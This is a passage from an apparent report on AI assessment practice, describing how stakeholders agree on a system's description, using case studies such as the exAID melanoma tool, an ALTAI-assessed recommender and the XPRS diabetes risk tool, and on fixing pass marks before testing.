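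Disagreement about the system's boundary often shows when one reviewer answers another's objection with "that isn't part of the system". Reviewers may also recommend changes that nobody involved has the power to make, such as retraining a model that the company only rents. Whoever draws the boundary can exclude a harm from the assessment without arguing that it is small. Zicari (2024), who leads an initiative that assesses AI systems with mixed groups of experts, tells assessors that some of the most important ethical and political considerations depend on which parts of the context they include.

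When reviewers have different dates in mind, their verb tenses show it. One reviewer, judging the prototype, writes that the software *cannot* read images from older X-ray machines, while another, judging the product at launch, writes that it *will* read images from all of them. A reviewer who dismisses a defect because the next version will fix it is assessing the next version, and should name that version in the verdict.

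Disagreements are hardest to notice when everyone accepts the same wording. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". To a statistician, accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that in the Act the word covers how well a system performs the task its provider designed it for. The European Commission has told standards bodies not to confuse this with statistical accuracy. An engineer and a lawyer could therefore both sign a description that promises "appropriate accuracy" while the engineer means a score on a test set and the lawyer means fitness for a purpose, including the risks to people's health and rights.

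Reviewers can also read the same output in two ways. *The Speculative Future of Conversational AI for Neurocognitive Disorder Screening* (2026), a study of what people want from future chatbots that screen for conditions such as dementia, warns that people may mistake a screening result for a formal diagnosis. A reviewer who reads "positive" as "see a doctor" will accept far more false alarms than one who reads it as "you have dementia". The assessor can find such a difference by asking each reviewer what evidence would prove the output false. If their answers differ, they have read the output differently.

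### A skin cancer tool with no settled users

*Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare* (Zicari, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) describes a project in which several of these disagreements arose together. Neural networks had matched dermatologists at recognising melanoma in experiments, but doctors were reluctant to use them, largely because the networks did not explain their results. Engineers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) had built an early prototype of exAID, an add-on designed to provide explanations. It examines images from a dermatoscope, an instrument for viewing skin under magnification, and looks for features that dermatologists already use, such as streaks or a bluish-white veil. It then writes an explanation and marks where each feature appears in the image.

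The engineers had not settled who would use the finished product, and had considered both dermatologists and patients screening themselves. Between November 2020 and March 2021, the project examined the design using Z-Inspection, the assessment method of Zicari's initiative. Three online workshops brought together 35 experts, including doctors, lawyers, philosophers, social scientists and machine learning engineers. They first asked whether anyone really needed the system as its designers had presented it. According to Zicari and colleagues, it soon became clear that stakeholders differed in the "scopes, timeframe, and the population in mind".

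The dermatologists' practical question about any suspicious mole was whether to cut it out. Doctors remove roughly 6 to 22 lesions for every melanoma they find, and many remove extra lesions for fear of being sued over a missed melanoma. The dermatologists wanted a tool that would spare patients some of these operations and explain its reasons, as a colleague does when giving a second opinion. They also saw a problem with exAID's explanations. Dermatologists have no uniformly accepted criteria for reading dermatoscope images, and many learned in weekend courses or taught themselves, so whether the explanations match expert criteria depends on which experts are chosen.

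The specialists in evidence-based medicine were more worried about *overdiagnosis*, or correctly diagnosing a condition that would never have harmed the patient. They cited an Australian study which estimated that 54% of melanoma diagnoses in women and 58% in men in 2012 were overdiagnoses. If that estimate held for the women using a new tool, at most 46 of every 100 melanomas it correctly found would be worth finding. The usual table of results counts all 100 as successes. The specialists wanted a table that separates harmful from harmless disease, and they asked whether the tool would detect any melanoma, melanoma of a certain thickness, or only melanoma that would go on to spread.

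They also objected to survival rates as a measure of success. People with harmless melanomas survive with or without treatment, so detecting more of these melanomas raises the survival rate without saving lives. The death rate across the whole population does not have this flaw. One person could say that the tool "improves outcomes" and mean a higher survival rate, while another could take the phrase to mean fewer deaths.

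The population health experts were thinking of people of colour, who get melanoma less often but are more likely to die of it because doctors tend to diagnose it later. For these patients the main problem is underdiagnosis, so a tool designed only to reduce unnecessary operations might not help them, or might make things worse. The prototype was unsuitable for them in any case, because its training data contained no darker skin. Zicari and colleagues conclude that it should be used only on the lightest three of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by how it reacts to the sun. The training data also lacked moles on the nails, the genitals and the lining of the mouth, and skin with tattoos or scars.

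Three experts spoke for patients, including a journalist who had undergone skin checks for his own research. They assumed that patients want doctors to find dangerous melanomas early and leave harmless marks alone. Self-screening could save people the cost and trouble of a visit, particularly in countries where the state doesn't pay for preventive checks. But it could also give patients a false sense of control, since a doctor would still have to decide on treatment. Patients who missed something might also blame themselves. The patient experts wanted explanations in everyday language and medical support, perhaps through a call centre, for anyone who received an alarming result.

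The project's discussion of self-screening also explains that a positive result means less when fewer of the people tested are ill, as the calculation above shows. It then describes a second problem, *spectrum bias*. A test's sensitivity and specificity depend on the mix of cases it is used on, so figures from a clinic may be too high for use at home. The table above keeps both figures at 90%, so it probably overstates the home app's performance.

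These four accounts fit at least two products. The dermatologists' tool starts with a mole that has already worried someone, and its main benefit is to provide a reason to leave the mole alone. The home tool starts with people who may have no symptoms, and it will send some of them to a doctor. It was also unclear whether exAID included the classifier, a question the paper doesn't discuss as such. DFKI had set out to add explanations to existing classifiers, but most of the experts' objections concerned the classifier and its training data. Someone who thought of exAID as the explanations alone could have accepted all of those objections and still judged it favourably.

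### The dispute over overdiagnosis

Settling on a product would not have ended the argument. The dermatologists said that melanoma is more likely to spread the longer it goes untreated, and that the operation is small and needs no general anaesthetic. They and an AI engineer argued that saving the patients whose melanomas would have spread outweighs a small harm to the others.

The evidence-based medicine experts replied that some patients survive a localised melanoma without treatment, and that no reliable test can identify them before surgery. Before anyone offered screening, they wanted robust evidence from randomised trials that it reduces illness or death. One of them had co-authored a systematic review that did not find such evidence. They argued that until it exists, the duty to do no harm counts against screening.

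The patient representative thought that patients should hear about the consequences and then choose. The evidence-based medicine experts doubted that such a choice would be free or informed, because so much depends on how doctors present it. The patient representative also disputed the phrase "small harm", arguing that only the patient can judge how small it is.

### What the workshops changed

Zicari and colleagues report that the discussions led DFKI to redefine its main aim, but they never state the new aim in a sentence. The original aim was to give dermatologists a qualified second opinion by explaining a classifier's decisions. Later, the paper describes exAID as a tool to help clinicians decide whether a lesion needs further steps. The conclusion adds that the engineers had not previously addressed overdiagnosis and now had to do so before deployment. The aim therefore seems to have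 shifted from explaining the classifier's decisions towards helping clinicians decide what to do about them. Leaving readers to infer this is a little awkward in a paper about clarifying a system's aim, because anyone who later wants to check the product against the new aim will first have to work out what it is.

DFKI's project page for exAID is clearer about the users. It describes one mode for diagnosis by medical professionals in clinical practice and another for education and development. It does not list patients screening themselves as users. DFKI has also built SkinDoc, a demonstrator for remote dermatology that, according to the German science news service idw, went on permanent display in Berlin in January 2025. In SkinDoc, the user photographs the skin, an AI assesses the image, and a doctor makes the final diagnosis. Applying an assessment of exAID to SkinDoc would first require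 checking who takes the pictures, with what equipment, and of whom.

The case is good evidence that members of a mixed group can have different products in mind, and that talking can reveal this. It is weaker evidence about the method. Zicari and colleagues say the method identified problems that traditional design engineering could not have found, but they studied one project with no control group. Perhaps an afternoon with one dermatologist and one epidemiologist would have raised overdiagnosis just as well. DFKI's own engineers and the people who ran the process helped write the paper, so nobody independent judged whether the process had worked. Zicari and colleagues acknowledge that no panel of patients took part, and they planned to include one in the next phase. They had not yet produced the revised design when they wrote the paper, so it cannot show that the new aim led to a better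 tool.

### Four assessments of one recommender

Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud (2026) found in *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* that these troubles can persist even after the product exists and everyone has agreed which part of it to assess. ALTAI is a voluntary checklist, written by an expert group that the European Commission appointed, which turns answers about an AI system into scores on seven aspects of trustworthiness. The system they studied was a product recommender on a Norwegian website where people buy and sell used goods.

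The three researchers, whose expertise covered human–computer interaction, machine learning and data protection, first agreed on the scope by mapping a buyer's path through the website and choosing the recommender as the part to assess. They tried one section of the checklist separately and compared notes on questions they had found unclear. Each then completed the whole checklist alone. A senior manager and a senior technical employee also completed it together on behalf of the website's owner. Approximate scores for four of the seven aspects follow.

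| Aspect | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 | Analyst 3 | Website's owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Fairness | 0 | 3 | Below 1 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Effects on society and the environment | Low to middling | 3 | 3.5 to 4 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Technical robustness and safety | Low to middling | 1.5 | Low | 1 to 1.5 |

The four assessors came closest to agreement on robustness, which they all scored fairly low. Their scores for transparency ranged from the bottom of the scale to about 4. The owner gave lower scores than two of the researchers for effects on society, so it was not simply favoring its own product.

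Tokas and colleagues attribute part of the spread to differences in expertise, interpretation and assumptions, and part to missing documents. The owner had bought the recommender off the shelf. The researchers had no full description of its design, training data or test results, and the owner's senior staff couldn't answer several questions about its internals. The checklist had no "don't know" option, so people had to guess. A zero could therefore mean that an analyst thought the recommender was opaque or that the analyst didn't know, and Tokas and colleagues are unsure which explains Analyst 1's low scores.

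Although the scope had been agreed, the authors found that the recommender's boundary was open to interpretation because it was embedded in a larger service. An analyst asked about fairness could consider the recommender alone or include the website's controls around it. Many questions also assumed that the respondent had developed the AI, and some recommendations suited a different kind of machine. One called for a "stop button", which makes sense for an autonomous vehicle but is hard to interpret for an online shop.

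The assessors were judging a finished product, but they knew about as little of its internals as they would have known of a system not yet built. Naming the component is therefore not enough for an early assessment. The four assessments had an agreed scope but no shared account of how the recommender worked, what surrounded it or what to assume where information was missing. The study is small, with one system and four assessments, three of them by the paper's own authors. They say they cannot cleanly separate the effects of missing information, ambiguous questions and differing values, and they draw no conclusion about whether the recommender is trustworthy.

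### Disagreement that a better description will not remove

Tokas and colleagues usefully distinguish differences in what people know from differences in their value judgements. Better documents and a clearer scope can reduce differences in knowledge, but differences in value judgements will remain, and assessors can only make them explicit. The balance between the two varies by subject. With enough documentation, people could in principle settle most questions about robustness by checking, but two well-informed people may still disagree about what is fair.

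An assessor can distinguish disagreements about the product from other disagreements by adding the missing detail to the description and asking the reviewers again. If exAID's description said "only dermatologists will use this, on moles they already suspect", objections to self-screening would no longer apply. Anyone who still objected would have a reason that doesn't depend on who uses the tool. The assessor could then ask what finding would change that person's mind. The evidence-based medicine experts had named one, a set of good trials showing that screening reduces illness or death, so at least part of their dispute with the dermatologists was about evidence. No trial could settle the patient representative's objection to "small harm", because trials can't establish how much a scar and a cancer diagnosis should matter to someone who would never have fallen ill.

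Some apparent conflicts of values exist only because of current practical limits. Zicari teaches a classification, proposed by Whittlestone and colleagues in 2019, that separates *true dilemmas*, in which nobody can satisfy both values, from *dilemmas in practice*, which arise from limits of technology, time or money, and from *false dilemmas*, in which a third option exists. Overdiagnosis is mostly a dilemma in practice, although it looks like a true dilemma when doctors have to choose between needless operations for some patients and deaths among others. If a test could show which melanomas would spread, doctors could leave the others alone and most of the argument would disappear, but no wording in exAID's description could substitute for such a test.

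The missing data on darker skin involves all three kinds of disagreement. Melanoma is 20 to 30 times less common among black people than among white people, and Zicari and colleagues discuss an argument that a tool aimed at lighter skin could therefore be fair, since it directs resources to where the need is greater. They counter that the death rate is higher among black patients, and that unequal overdiagnosis may account for part of the difference in incidence. Whether it does is a question of evidence, but how much weight a rarer but deadlier disease deserves is a question of values, which they leave open. A description of the tool can settle only the disagreement about the product, by stating which skin types the builders intend it for and what will happen when someone with a different skin type tries to use it.

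Treating every disagreement as a gap in the description is risky, because whoever writes the description can hide a dispute about values by defining success as "melanomas detected", which counts every overdiagnosis as a benefit. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) warns against making perspectives in AI design too uniform, and calls for better ways to preserve and communicate disagreement. For an early assessment, that can mean giving two verdicts on the same description. The assessor might report that a tool is acceptable to someone who regards a needless excision as a minor harm, but not to someone who wants trial evidence first. A hospital can use that report to see which judgement it would have to make for itself.

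## How stakeholders can reach agreement on the description

People can agree on what a system will be without agreeing on whether anyone should build it. A radiologist who worries about overdiagnosis and one who doesn't can both sign a description that states whether the AI or the radiologist reads the X-ray first, so that they are at least judging the same system.

To agree on the description, the stakeholders follow eight steps. They choose participants, settle their vocabulary, list candidate uses, write scenarios, write separate drafts and compare them, choose a primary use, record dissent, and sign and date the result. Researchers have tried most of these steps on real projects, but the full sequence is untested. The hospital that wants software for breast X-rays can serve as the example.

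### People and words

The hospital and the vendor will finish quickly if they work alone, and only they can bind each other by contract. A wider group is slower but knows more. Radiologists know what they do with a flagged image on a busy day, and women who come for screening know what it is like to wait a week after a recall letter. Choosing participants usually goes wrong because the builder invites people it already gets on with. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for deliberation about AI policy, calls for a stakeholder map with a reason for including each participant. The map should also list the groups nobody invited, so that an assessor can see whose objections are missing.

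Under the same framework, the group writes a charter that includes fallback procedures. When writing it, the group should decide who will break a deadlock, while nobody knows which side that choice will favour.

Participants can borrow definitions from a law or standard, or write their own. Regulators and other outsiders will understand borrowed definitions, but these can surprise participants, as "accuracy" in the EU's AI Act does. Definitions written for the project will fit it but may mislead outsiders. Either way, groups tend to define technical terms and leave ordinary words undefined. Participants can quickly check whether they agree on an ordinary word by applying it to a borderline case, such as whether an image has been "read" if the software finds nothing in it and no radiologist opens it.

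### Uses, scenarios and separate drafts

The group should list candidate uses before anyone argues for one. It can start from the prototype to find uses that the vendor can deliver, or from the staff's problems to find uses that somebody wants, including a few that need no AI. The hospital's list might include a second reader that checks after the radiologist, a first reader that clears normal images, a sorter that moves suspicious images up the queue, and a training aid. It should also include uses that nobody in the room wants but others might, such as an insurer buying the scores. If the list contains only what the prototype already does, the group will later believe it chose that use, even though it never considered an alternative.

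A scenario follows one use from beginning to end. Z-Inspection, the assessment method that Zicari's initiative applied to the skin-lesion tool, has a template for this. Its headings cover the aim, the people involved, their hopes and worries, the setting, their interaction with the system, the technology, any field tests, intellectual property, the law and ethics approval. A form like this exposes gaps, but a short story is better at showing the order of events:

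> On Friday afternoon, the software clears 70 images and flags 5. The only radiologist on duty opens the 5 flagged images. On Monday, a woman whose image was among the 70 calls to say she can feel a lump.

Readers of this story will want to know who looked at her image, which they might never have thought to ask if they had read only the phrase "first reader". Scenarios are of little use if everything in them goes well, or if they stop at the radiologist's screen and leave out the letter to the patient.

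Next, each party fills in the description alone, and a neutral person compares the drafts. Drafting together is faster, but the first or most senior person to speak tends to shape what everyone else writes. With three parties and ten fields, there are only 30 entries to compare, and every mismatch goes on the agenda. An editor may later hide a disagreement behind vague wording, for example by reconciling "the radiologist reads every image" and "the radiologist reads flagged images" as "the radiologist remains involved".

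### Choosing, dissenting and signing

The group can choose one primary use or keep several equal ones. With a single use, the assessor has only one environment to consider. Several uses keep the vendor's options open, but each needs its own description of the environment and its own verdict. The hospital might choose to use the system as a second reader because a radiologist still sees every image, or as a first reader because that saves more of the radiologists' time. The group then lists the remaining uses as exclusions or leaves them for a separate assessment. Groups often avoid the choice by adopting a phrase broad enough to cover every member's preferred use, such as "supports radiologists in screening".

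*Deciding how to respond* proposes handling dissent with an argument log, a structured record of arguments, judgements and counter-judgements. Naming objectors makes them accountable, but anonymity protects people such as a junior radiologist who disagrees with the head of department. Each objection should identify the field it concerns and what would resolve it, because an entry like "Some participants had concerns" is useless to an assessor. If an objection could change the verdict, the field stays open.

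The *baseline* is the dated version of the description on which an assessment rests. If stakeholders sign it early, with some fields still open, the assessor can start on claims that don't depend on those fields. Waiting produces a tidier document, but it may come too late to affect the product. Signing should mean only agreeing that the description identifies the system under assessment. Otherwise, opponents of the product will refuse to sign even an accurate description. The signatories also need enough authority to keep the promises in the description, which a sales manager may not have.

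Baselines matter partly because people leave projects. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, examined AI projects at a company and a public agency and found that both teams had changed during the project. Three successive teams had worked on the agency's model. One person who had been there earlier said that answering questions about long-finished work "felt a little messy".

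### How Z-Inspection works

Z-Inspection comes closest to covering the early steps. Zicari distinguishes its *post hoc* assessments of finished systems from *ante hoc* ones, in which the assessors help design a future system. According to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website, the method has three phases. In the set-up phase, the organisers define the scope and assemble a team of ethicists, lawyers, technical and subject experts, and representatives of users or affected people. In the assess phase, the team uses scenarios to look for problems and for conflicts between values. In the resolve phase, it addresses those conflicts and makes recommendations.

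Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, set out the middle phase in more detail:

1. The team treats the initial design as a claim and gathers evidence for and against it, such as documents, code and studies.
2. Working groups on different subjects study the same scenarios independently and in parallel. This is meant to avoid cognitive biases and make full use of each group's expertise.
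3. Each group circulates a preliminary report to the whole team, then writes its final report in its own words, or "open vocabulary".
4. Each group translates its issues into a "closed vocabulary", the four principles and seven requirements of the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI.
5. The team merges these translations and makes recommendations.

The common vocabulary helps a kidney specialist and a lawyer notice that they have raised the same problem. *Auditing of AI* (2024), a review article, describes this as a structured way for experts from different backgrounds to reach agreement.

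Stakeholders may, however, be agreeing only on labels. In the diabetes project that Beuthan and colleagues report, the medical group's first complaint was that nobody had explained how the tool's output would support medical decisions. This was translated into the closed vocabulary as an issue of "Transparency & Human Agency and Oversight", which is much harder for a developer to act on. Most of the ethical issues also fitted several labels, so two groups could put the same problem under different ones. Teams that use the method should keep the original wording next to the translation.

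### The diabetes tool

A *polygenic risk score* estimates a person's inherited risk of a disease by adding up the weak effects of many genetic variants. A doctor who has only the score can't explain much to a patient. Researchers at Seoul National University therefore built XPRS, which uses charts to show how much each gene and variant contributes to the score. They developed it for type 2 diabetes using data from Korean and Japanese cohorts.

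Sixteen people wrote the paper about the assessment of XPRS. Seven were in a group on ethics, law and human rights, five in a medical group and two in a technical group. Zicari led the project, and a doctoral student joined the workshops. Two members of the medical group had created XPRS, so although the group reserved its later meetings for assessment, its findings came partly from people judging their own work. The paper lists no patients among the participants.

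Beuthan and colleagues report several tensions:

- A fuller explanation is harder to use in a short consultation, but a simpler one may hide the uncertainty.
- Using more of a patient's genome may improve the score slightly, at the cost of processing more highly sensitive data.
- Patients may want the raw results but mistake a risk score for a diagnosis, and some would rather not know their risk at all.
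- Suspending the tool when its accuracy drops would protect patients from bad scores but could delay care. It is unclear whether the developers, the hospital or the regulator would give the order.

The groups may also have had different products in mind. The technical group assumed that patients would get their results from a doctor and never see the tool's output. If patients did see it, the group wrote, "It opens a can of worms!" The medical group wanted separate explanations for professionals and patients. These positions are compatible if the doctor goes through the patient's explanation during a consultation, but not if the patient opens it at home. The mismatch is visible because the groups wrote separate reports, but the paper's conclusions don't resolve it.

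Beuthan and colleagues report that the participants came to treat explanation as a main design aim instead of an add-on. They report no changes to the software. They plan a user study to find out whether the explanations improve people's understanding and decisions. They call for accuracy thresholds but don't set any.

The paper's main lesson is that an explainable score isn't necessarily useful. It advises future projects to define the intended use, the users, and the conditions in which nobody should use the tool at the outset. XPRS still lacked much of this. The paper describes the risk score as primarily for screening populations, but its examples of how clinicians might use XPRS are about individual patients. The medical group was still asking who would use the tool, at what point in a patient's care, and for which decisions. The process had shown that someone needed to choose a primary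 use, but nobody had done so.

To save time, the human rights group had ChatGPT produce a first list of risks, following a method from the Council of Europe. The list included points the group had missed, but it needed substantial correction. It also made discussion harder because nobody in the group could explain the entries or felt responsible for them. Newer models would presumably make fewer mistakes, but even a good entry in a baseline presents the same problem if a signatory can't explain it.

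### Handing a plan to non-technical colleagues

Company teams rarely have months for this, and many rely on meetings and a shared document. *AI LEGO* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a web tool for handing early plans from developers to product managers and designers. The developer describes the plan in blocks, one for each stage of development, with a prompt for each block. The others review the blocks using a list of questions, such as whether the chosen measures are enough to judge the system's success. A fuller version lets them invent affected people, or *personas*, whose reactions GPT-4 simulates.

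Wu and colleagues tested the tool with 18 practitioners in six teams, each made up of a developer, a product manager and a designer who did not know one another. The developers wrote plans for systems based on real AI incidents. The product managers and designers then looked for harmful design choices separately, spending about 15 minutes on each plan. Everyone used the tool and two others, in an order that varied between teams.

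| Tool | Average number of problems found | Median likelihood of the harm, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Docs with a standard harm worksheet | 1.9 | 2 |
| AI LEGO with checklists | 3.7 | 3 |
| AI LEGO with checklists and personas | 5.6 | 3.25 |

Two of the researchers rated the harms without knowing which tool had produced them. They judged the harms found with AI LEGO more likely to occur, but no more severe.

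Only twelve people reviewed the plans, and the tool's inventors ran the study. It also measured how many problems the reviewers found, not whether they agreed. Reviewers probably understood the AI LEGO plans better, since they complained of jargon and inconsistent structure only in the Google Docs plans. A more direct test would have been to have the three teammates describe the finished system separately and then compare their answers.

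### Can the proposed tool do what it promises?

Stakeholders can agree on every field of a description and still have described a system that won't work. *Recentering Validity Considerations through Early-Stage Deliberations Around AI and Policy Design* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from child welfare. Staff who screen reports of maltreatment have to judge whether a child is in immediate danger. The usual AI tool predicts whether the child will later be placed outside the home, so even a perfect prediction would not measure immediate danger.

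Developers are unlikely to notice this alone, because what counts as "risk" depends partly on the law and on the rules that staff must follow. Kawakami and colleagues therefore want policymakers, frontline workers, community members, developers and managers to discuss such questions at the start of a project. Their short position paper does not test this proposal, and it leaves open whether such discussions would have enough power to change anything.

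The same researchers then developed a toolkit, *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024), working for eight months with 32 people from four American public agencies and three community advocacy groups. It contains 132 questions about goals and intended use, society and law, data and modelling, and governance. Participants were drawn to questions that bring out differences between stakeholders, such as what problem the tool should solve and what "fair" means in that setting. Most toolkits start after someone has decided to build the system, but this one includes the option of not building it.

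The agencies planned to pilot the guidebook, so the study shows which questions practitioners think they should ask, but not whether asking them improves decisions. A group following the eight steps could pick a dozen of the questions to use when it agrees on its vocabulary and lists candidate uses.

### Putting an outsider in charge

Kim and colleagues have a third party do the questioning to reduce conflicts of interest. The assessor first identifies people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities. The assessor interviews them about each stage of the project and collects data, code and documents. The assessor uses a scoring guide to rate both the process and its outcomes on four levels, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and writes a report with an overall grade and recommendations.

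The researchers tried this on a large company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, interviewing four people about the first and seven about the second. At the company, managers had pushed for the project to show that they were doing something with AI, though there was little evidence that it was feasible. Nobody had adequately consulted the intended users. A designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for", and the company never deployed it. An outsider who asked at the start for the end-users' names would probably have exposed the problem.

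Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance also heard a ten-minute presentation on the framework and answered questions about it. They mostly thought it sound and easy to learn, though one found it too high-level and another thought it less suited to general-purpose AI. Their approval is weak evidence, since they had not used the framework. The pilots mainly tested the interviews, because the researchers did not collect data on outcomes such as the models' performance. Both pilots also looked back at existing systems, so using the framework before a system exists remains untested.

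### Who decides, and who gets heard

When stakeholders can't agree, the result of a majority vote depends on who is in the group. With six engineers and one patient, the engineers' view will usually win. Giving everyone a veto would let the vendor block any entry it finds inconvenient. The buyer could decide instead, but seldom suffers the harm the system causes.

It seems better to divide the decision among the participants. The vendor decides what it is willing to build, the buyer decides what it is willing to accept, and regulators and courts decide what the law allows. Nobody decides what another participant thinks of the product. If the vendor and buyer still want different systems, the assessor can assess two descriptions or stop, because a compromise would describe a system that neither of them wants.

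Affected people usually have none of these powers, and sometimes they are absent from the discussion. Kim and colleagues interviewed nobody from affected communities in either pilot. One user of the housing tool doubted that people in need of housing would understand the interview questions at all. That is mainly a reason to change the questions. Few people can comment on "problem formulation", but most could say what they would do if a computer moved them down a housing list and nobody explained why.

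The timing of the conversation also matters. Data & Society's (2026) AI impact assessment toolkit recommends checking prospective systems against community members' concerns while the buyer is still requesting information from vendors and can decide not to buy. Consulting people during deployment also has some value, according to the toolkit, but by then they have far less influence over the product.

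Using simulated people can save time, but one designer in the AI LEGO study worried about not knowing whether the generated concerns were true or which mattered most. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* says that personas can give an overview of different users and help to plan public engagement, but can't replace reading the literature and talking to experts about marginalised groups.

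Through this process, affected people can insist on a written answer to each objection and can refuse to sign, but they cannot stop a product. If they refuse to sign, the baseline should show the missing signature.

### Agreement that comes too easily

Stakeholders who agree quickly may have chosen a phrase vague enough for each of them to interpret differently, such as "Clinicians will retain oversight." Rereading the phrase won't reveal these differences, because each person will read it the way they did before.

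Asking the signatories separately what will happen in particular cases works better. For example, if the software clears an image that no radiologist has opened, does the woman get a letter saying that all is well? If the radiologist disagrees with a flag, can she dismiss it alone? If the answers differ, the group has agreed on the wording but not yet on the system. Someone who missed the meetings should answer the same questions using only the document, because the participants may be relying on something they discussed but didn't write down.

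Some vagueness is deliberate. A vendor that does not yet know whether its software will handle images from older machines may write a vague sentence to avoid the embarrassment of a blank field, though marking the field as undecided would be more honest.

### Can conditional verdicts replace agreement?

When stakeholders disagree about a field in the description, an assessor can also assess each option and give conditional verdicts, such as "trustworthy if used only by dermatologists." This can let the group postpone choosing a primary use, because the assessor reports on use by dermatologists and use by patients at home, and a buyer chooses between them later.

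This becomes unmanageable when many fields are in dispute. If *n* fields have two options each, there are 2ⁿ possible systems, so two disputes produce 4 and six produce 64. Some combinations will be absurd and others will deserve the same verdict, but beyond two or three disputes, talking them through is probably less work. The parties also have to agree on everything outside the condition. The condition "only by dermatologists" leaves open whether they will use the tool on moles that already worry them or on every mole they see. As with self-screening, a positive result means much less in the second case.

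Someone also has to ensure that the condition holds. A hospital can restrict the tool to dermatologists' accounts, and an assessor can test that restriction. But if a vendor sells the tool in an app store with a notice that it is for dermatologists, anyone can use it. The technical group in the diabetes project suggested a partial safeguard, a warning whenever a patient's data fall outside the range of the training data, but noted that people stop paying attention when warnings are too frequent.

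When people repeat a verdict that a tool is trustworthy under certain conditions, such as use only by dermatologists, they tend to leave out the conditions, and vendors have a strong incentive to do so. The assessor should therefore state what enforces each condition. If nothing restricts the tool to dermatologists, the verdict should cover everyone who will actually have access to it.

### Slow workshops and convenient ones

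Critics could object that this process takes months and mainly helps the developer, who can say afterwards that it consulted widely. Both objections have some merit. The diabetes project's log runs from March to June 2025, and when the paper followed in 2026, the tool's clinical use was still not settled. Kim and colleagues worry that organisations will use assurance for "performative compliance". In both the skin-lesion and the diabetes projects, the tool's developers helped write the account of its assessment.

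The usual answer to concerns about time is that early consultation saves time later. The GovAI Coalition's *Community Engagement Handbook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this among its talking points for persuading an agency's leaders, but does not present it as a measured result. Individual failures are better evidence. Kawakami and colleagues recount in their guidebook study that Michigan's unemployment agency used a fraud detection system for more than two years before it realised that the system had falsely flagged over 90% of its cases, affecting hundreds of thousands of people. A few months of workshops would have been a small burden by comparison, though nobody can show that they would have caught the fault. Kim and colleagues suggest that when resources are short, an assessment may be most valuable early. It need not take long, since the hospital's two reviewers could agree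 within an hour on who reads the image first.

A precise description can be used against the developer. It is much easier to show that a company is selling a second reader as a first reader than to prove that it has broken a promise to be responsible. But people outside the company need to have the description. Kim and colleagues suggest studying whether regular publication of assurance reports would make organisations more accountable, and the same could be tried with baselines and recorded dissent. If the developer chooses the participants, keeps the minutes and publishes only the conclusion, critics are right that the process gives it cover, and a patients' group may do better to stay away and publish its objections itself.

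## Setting pass marks before the system is built

Stakeholders can sign a description that no test result could contradict. The payroll company claimed that its code-review agent would miss no more programming errors than its engineers do now, but it put off setting the *pass mark*, the measurable threshold that the finished system must reach. Until the company sets it, it can call almost any test result a success.

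### Turning an aim into a claim that can fail

*Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare* recommends treating the aim of a future AI system as a claim that someone has to validate before deployment. Zicari and colleagues adapt a method called Claims, Arguments, and Evidence to design a system rather than audit one. Medical research and the experts' views supply the evidence, and arguments link it to the claim. When the arguments conflict, as they did over the skin-lesion tool, the team records the conflict for the designers to deal with later.

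"The software will help radiologists find cancers" is not yet much of a claim, because one extra cancer found in ten years would satisfy it. To make it testable, the hospital has to name a property, a population, a measure, a comparison, a threshold and the confidence it requires. If the software is to check images after a radiologist has read them, the hospital might write:

| Part of the claim | Entry |
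|---|---|
| Property | Finding cancers at screening |
| Population | Women aged 50 to 70 who attend routine screening here, imaged on the hospital's present machines |
| Measure | Share of cancers that the radiologist clears, counting every cancer that a biopsy confirms within two years |
| Comparison | The same radiologists working without the software |
| Threshold | At least 5 percentage points lower |
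| Confidence | 95% that the true difference is at least that large |

The right pass marks depend on how the system will be used. In *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI*, Morley, Morton and colleagues (2021) note that a triage tool must be good at telling patients apart, while a tool that predicts risk for a shared decision must be accurate for every type of patient. They want developers and clinical users to agree in advance on what counts as "correct".

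The measure is the easiest entry to leave vague. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of "bleeding". The odds ratio ranged from 0.23 to 0.94 across these definitions, where 1 means no difference between the groups.

AI tests have the same weakness. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put the same questions to language models in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points on most of the tests. The two forms used different scoring methods, so the gap came from the measurement rather than the models. One model scored 90% on a bias test with answer options and 99% without them. If the pass mark had been "95% on the bias test", that model would have passed only in the open-ended form, and few people would think to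 write down which form to use.

### Why the pass mark comes first

People who choose a measure after seeing the results can pick the one on which their system did best without quoting a false number. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, describes a comparison in which one training method led on validation accuracy at a fixed step, while another led by about 67% on the highest reward within the full budget. The guide calls choosing between such measures afterwards "a reward hack you run on yourself", meaning a way to score well without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

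Medicine has better evidence of how often this happens, because researchers register the main outcome of a clinical trial in advance. In a 2009 study that Prieto and colleagues review, 46 of 147 properly registered trials had a published main outcome that differed from the registered one. In 19 of the 23 cases where the effect of the change could be judged, it favoured a statistically significant result. A change does not prove bias, since there can be good scientific reasons for it, but it is hard to explain 19 out of 23 by such reasons alone.

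Comparing the final report with the latest registered plan can miss earlier changes. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* found that, of 292 German trials, 55% had changed their main outcome after the study started and 23% had changed it in a major way. In 41 trials, the latest registry entry matched the publication, and only the older entries revealed the change. An assessor therefore needs every dated version of a pass mark.

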